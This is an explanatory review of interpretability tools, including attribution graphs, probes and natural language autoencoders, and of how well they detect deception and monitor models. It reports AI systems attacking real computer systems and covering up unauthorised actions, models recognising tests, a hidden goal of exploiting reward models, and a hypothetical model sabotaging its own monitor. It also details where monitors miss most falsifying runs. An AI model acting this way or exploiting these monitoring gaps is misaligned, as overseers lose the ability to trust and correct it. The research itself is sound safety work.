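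Structure was less useful for sorting failures into types. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed 23 attribution graphs of failures on realistic benchmarks and found no single structural measure that divided them into clear groups. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), which used graphs of attention weights, found that the structural signs of a hallucination varied between model families.

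### Why a wrong sum is not a lie

A program can check whether 14 + 7 is 21, but no such check exists for deception, because deception depends on what a model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, a definition that excludes honest mistakes and hallucinations.

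A deceptive model may also reason without mistakes. For example, it could correctly work out that an audit will miss a transaction and plan accordingly. CRV is meant to detect faulty computation, and successful deception may involve none. Since CRV transferred poorly even from arithmetic to word problems, there is little reason to expect its error signs to reveal deception.

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) applied attribution graphs to a simple form of concealment. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden and then asked for it. Of the ten secrecy-related features that appeared most often, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" fed into far more of the others than the rest did. Setting both to negative strengths made the model reveal the key in every case where it had previously withheld it. Other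 pairs from the same ten did this 45.8% of the time on average.

The graphs therefore helped to find influential features. But Lim and colleagues did not build a detector, and a trustworthy assistant should often keep a password secret when told to. Steering results also can't replace a test of detection, because *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found cases in which detecting deception and controlling it did not succeed together.

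### What a test on deception would need

The hardest requirement to meet is a set of cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues describe three ways these labels can be wrong. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be following a learned reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may be role-playing. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a false statement is sincere.

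Researchers can distinguish a strategy from a reflex by changing what the listener knows. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues also consider easier ways of getting labels, such as counting any statement that the model believes to be false, or training models to deceive. They think these would help but not be enough.

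*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses a benchmark that counts a wrong multiple-choice answer as a lie if the model knows the right answer but the prompt involves a harmful purpose. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, similar behaviour looked more like muddled attention than a plan to mislead. If the same is true of other models, this benchmark could penalise a detector for correctly finding no deception.

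The study would also need a feature-list baseline. Researchers could train the same kind of classifier on the same examples and tokens, adding information in stages:

1. the model's raw activations
2. the active features and their strengths
3. the features together with products of pairs
4. the features together with the edges of the attribution graph

Another control could keep the same features but shuffle the edges between them. If the real edges predicted errors no better than shuffled edges or products of feature pairs, tracing the graph would add nothing to detection.

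Evidence on these comparisons is mixed. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features detected lies about as well as raw activations did. Adding pairwise products of raw activations lowered the average AUROC in Mistral-Small 24B from 0.47 to 0.42, but the study did not test products of features, and both classifiers did worse than guessing on average. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict when a model's reasoning would commit to deception. Measures of attention, which reflect routing, did better than activations in three of four models, but the best score was only about 0.69. The text alone gave a score of roughly 0.5.

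Researchers should then test the detector on kinds of misconduct absent from its training. For example, they could train it on invented test results and test it on concealed sabotage. Moustafa and colleagues' results show that performance can drop a lot in this kind of test. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie had an average AUROC of 93, though they also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had lied. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which analysed 2,000 probes, recommends separate probes for specific threats instead of a universal detector. If graph-based detectors transferred better than probes, that could justify the extra resources they require.

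Finally, the results should include recall at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects when AI agents falsify their work. Its AUROC was 97.9, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

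## Relational explanations beside simpler ways of monitoring a model

A developer may want to watch everything a model does, or to find out why it did one particular thing. A tool for watching all traffic has to use little computation and rarely raise false alarms. CRV uses too much computation and raises too many false alarms for this. An investigation of a single incident can take days and use far more computation, but it has to explain the incident well enough for people to act on the explanation. Relational explanations suit investigations much better than routine monitoring, though simpler tools are often enough for investigations too.

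### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from breaking models down into interacting parts towards two more immediate problems: monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

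The team wants to improve monitors that inspect activations, partly because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors that only read text will miss more.

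The other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has had to investigate such cases and explain them publicly. According to Lindsey, the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision.

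Circuits can still help with the second of these questions, because an attribution graph can show a path from some part of the prompt to the decision. But an investigator can also rewrite that part of the prompt and see within minutes whether the behaviour goes away.

### Google DeepMind's case for simple methods

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now picks problems that it thinks matter for the safe development of highly capable AI, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for a longer-term aim. The team recommends trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought first, and using more complex methods only when those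 fail.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda described two cases that influenced this view. In the first, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model treat the tests as real use, which made them informative again. Nanda said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this.

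The second case, his own team's 2024 work on SAEs, fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw. SAEs helped suggest unexpected explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew the concept.

This is good evidence against using a large dictionary to look for a known concept. It is weaker evidence about relational explanations, because neither case includes a comparison between an attribution graph and another method. The steering vector shows how Sonnet behaves when it no longer recognises a test, but not what in the prompt led it to recognise the test.

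Nanda also gave the hypothetical example of a model that puts a serious security hole into the code that monitors it. An investigation would have to establish whether the model did so deliberately or because it was confused, since nobody will respond properly without a rigorous case for one or the other. He thinks interpretability researchers are well placed to make that case but may not need to look at mechanisms, or even activations, to do it.

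One commenter replied to Nanda, Engels and colleagues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. Nanda leaves room for research driven by curiosity, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has found something it can validate on a task, which is a short time to show that a theory of how models compute is worth having.

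*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead to how researchers judge interpretability methods. These methods have the added burden of working with a model's internals, but researchers compare them with methods that don't, so work survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not it leads to any understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatists that research should start from actual behaviour and data, but argues that both they and those who want a full bottom-up understanding miss something.

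Researchers also disagree about how much interpretability has already achieved. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists practical successes, such as the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), which led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that studying mechanisms can have useful results that nobody planned, though most of them made models more capable or efficient, not easier to monitor. Full understanding may also take less work than the pragmatists assume if Cammarata is right that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, with AI agents running experiments on a large scale.

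### How a natural language autoencoder works

Someone has to interpret the features in a feature list, and both the features and the connections in an attribution graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report

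fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of short texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

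This procedure doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose. To check the final versions for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

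### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned others.

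The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, then looked for such examples and found them. This is the kind of root-cause analysis that Lindsey describes, and the researchers did not need a circuit to do it.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted a conversation as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. This rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

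Nobody can directly observe whether the model had recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. The percentages mean little, because sampling more tokens would raise them. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the few sentences where the model mentioned its suspicion. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might detect the same thing.

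### Finding a hidden goal without its training data

The NLA benchmark used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had trained their transcoder partly on the fictional documents used to give the model that goal, and an auditor of a real model may not have such documents.

This time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only, and gave them to an AI agent that had to find what explained the model's odd habits. The agent succeeded in 12–15% of its attempts with the NLA, and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

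This is a clear improvement on a task that matters for auditing, although the agent with the NLA still failed more than four times out of five. The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the modified model, so it already contained whatever that model had learned from the documents. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward models behind them, so an auditor who picked the wrong layer would have missed the goal. When the agent could search just the part of the training data that contained the documents, it did well without the NLA, and adding the NLA did not improve its results.

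### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but this difference was too unreliable for judging single claims.

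These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text, so they don't show how often an NLA makes up claims about the model's reasoning. A false report that the model is planning to deceive someone would be much harder to catch. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. The verbaliser is a whole language model, so it may add inferences that aren't in the activation. A probe or an SAE feature has less scope to do this because it is a simple calculation on the activation.

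### Whether a sentence can state a relation

A sentence can express some relations that a feature list leaves out, such as whether the acid harms the dye or the dye harms the acid. If the activation encodes such a relation, an NLA's output could include it.

"The model answered Austin because it had worked out that the state was Texas" is a causal claim about how the model's own steps relate across several layers and tokens, but the verbaliser receives only one activation from one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. The verbaliser could still write such a claim, perhaps correctly, by guessing from the contents of the activation.

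The researchers checked a guess of this kind in one case from the audit. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

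An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When it wrote the answer, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output, though it attended to both. A feature list would have contained "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" without showing which one the model used or where it came from. The NLA supplied a hypothesis, and the graph provided a test of the relational part. The evidence about deception is weaker because it depends on where a word appeared in descriptions that are often wrong.

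Another way to check a sentence is to edit it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

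This shows that the description captured something that affects the answer, but not that the relation between "even" and "reward" mattered, because replacing a reward feature with a penalty feature might have the same effect. A stricter test would keep all the words but swap their roles, changing "even numbers earn a reward and odd ones a penalty" to "odd numbers earn a reward and even ones a penalty". If the reconstructor produced the same activation for both, the relation would be in the description but not in the activation.

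### Cost, speed and coverage

Once trained, the tools differ greatly in how much computation they need. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, a linear probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, which is negligible. Computing every feature in a million-feature dictionary takes 5 billion, roughly as many as running a 5-billion-parameter model on that token. Monitoring only a few chosen features takes about as little computation as using probes.

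An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on one token takes roughly 500 times as much computation as the model used to process that token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A full attribution graph for a 100-token prompt would need more than 20,000 backward passes with 235 features active per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and someone would still have to label and group the nodes.

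The methods rank differently by training compute. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That is much less than the 3,844 GPU-hours Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, though the NLA covers only one layer.

| | Linear probe | Feature list | NLA | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
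| Needed beforehand | Labelled examples | A trained dictionary | Two trained copies of the model | Trained transcoders |
| Speed | Immediate | Fast, especially for a few features | Slow | Slowest, because people have to interpret it |
| Coverage | One known concept in all traffic | Concepts in the dictionary | Any concept the model can put into words, at selected tokens | One token of one reply |
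| Answer | A score | Names and strengths | Sentences, some of them false | Paths from the prompt to the output |
| Main use | Watching all traffic | Watching chosen features, finding unexpected ones | Suggesting explanations | Testing an explanation |

Some newer tools fall between these categories. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses gradients averaged over many tokens to read out the concepts in a layer's activations. An improved version, the J++ lens, is better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning and still needs only one linear calculation per layer. For the Dallas prompt, a lens of this kind might show that "Texas" was present, but not that "Austin" depended on it.

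A developer could use several tools in sequence. Suppose a probe flags 1% of a million conversations, and an NLA then reads 50 tokens in each of those 10,000. The NLA would write 250 million tokens, compared with 25 billion if it did the same for all million conversations. Researchers could then build attribution graphs for the handful of cases where the cause mattered and was still unclear.

The later tools in this arrangement cannot catch what the probe misses, because they receive only the cases it flags. At a similarly strict threshold, the probe in *AgentDecept* missed about four in five falsifying runs, and better graphs would not recover such cases. Relational methods can help a little at the first stage by showing which feature to monitor, as Anthropic did with the features for desperation.

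### Reliable effects or mechanisms

Some critics think developers should focus less on a model's internals and more on whether they can reliably predict and control its output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results of the Claude 3 Sonnet study using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

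They consider this a serious problem because researchers use steering to confirm a feature's label as well as to control the model, and if steering is unreliable, it is a poor tool for both.

Relational explanations could account for this fragility, but they would excuse any failure unless researchers can predict where steering will fail. If a feature's effect depends on which other features are active, the same steering should work in one context and fail in another. Ronge and colleagues' results also concern features rather than circuits, and they come from a different model from the one in the original study, on the assumption that different models learn similar features.

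The better reason to study mechanisms is that understanding them may help predict behaviour in untested situations. Suppose two models refuse to commit blackmail in every test, one because its harm features are active and the other because it detects that it is being tested. Their test results are the same, but the second model may behave differently in a real situation.

A few predictions of this kind have succeeded. For example, GPT-2 small made errors predicted from its indirect-object circuit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless request, as the graph of a failed jailbreak had suggested it would. But a mechanism found on ordinary prompts may not be the one the model uses on unusual prompts.

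Testing a mechanistic hypothesis doesn't always require a graph either. A developer could compare the two models by making the blackmail scenario more realistic, or by subtracting a "this is a test" direction as in the Sonnet 4.5 case. A graph would be worth the extra work only if it helped researchers predict something that these simpler experiments would not have found. Researchers could measure this by giving one group the graphs, another the feature lists and a third only the ability to rewrite prompts, then asking all three to predict the model's replies to new prompts.
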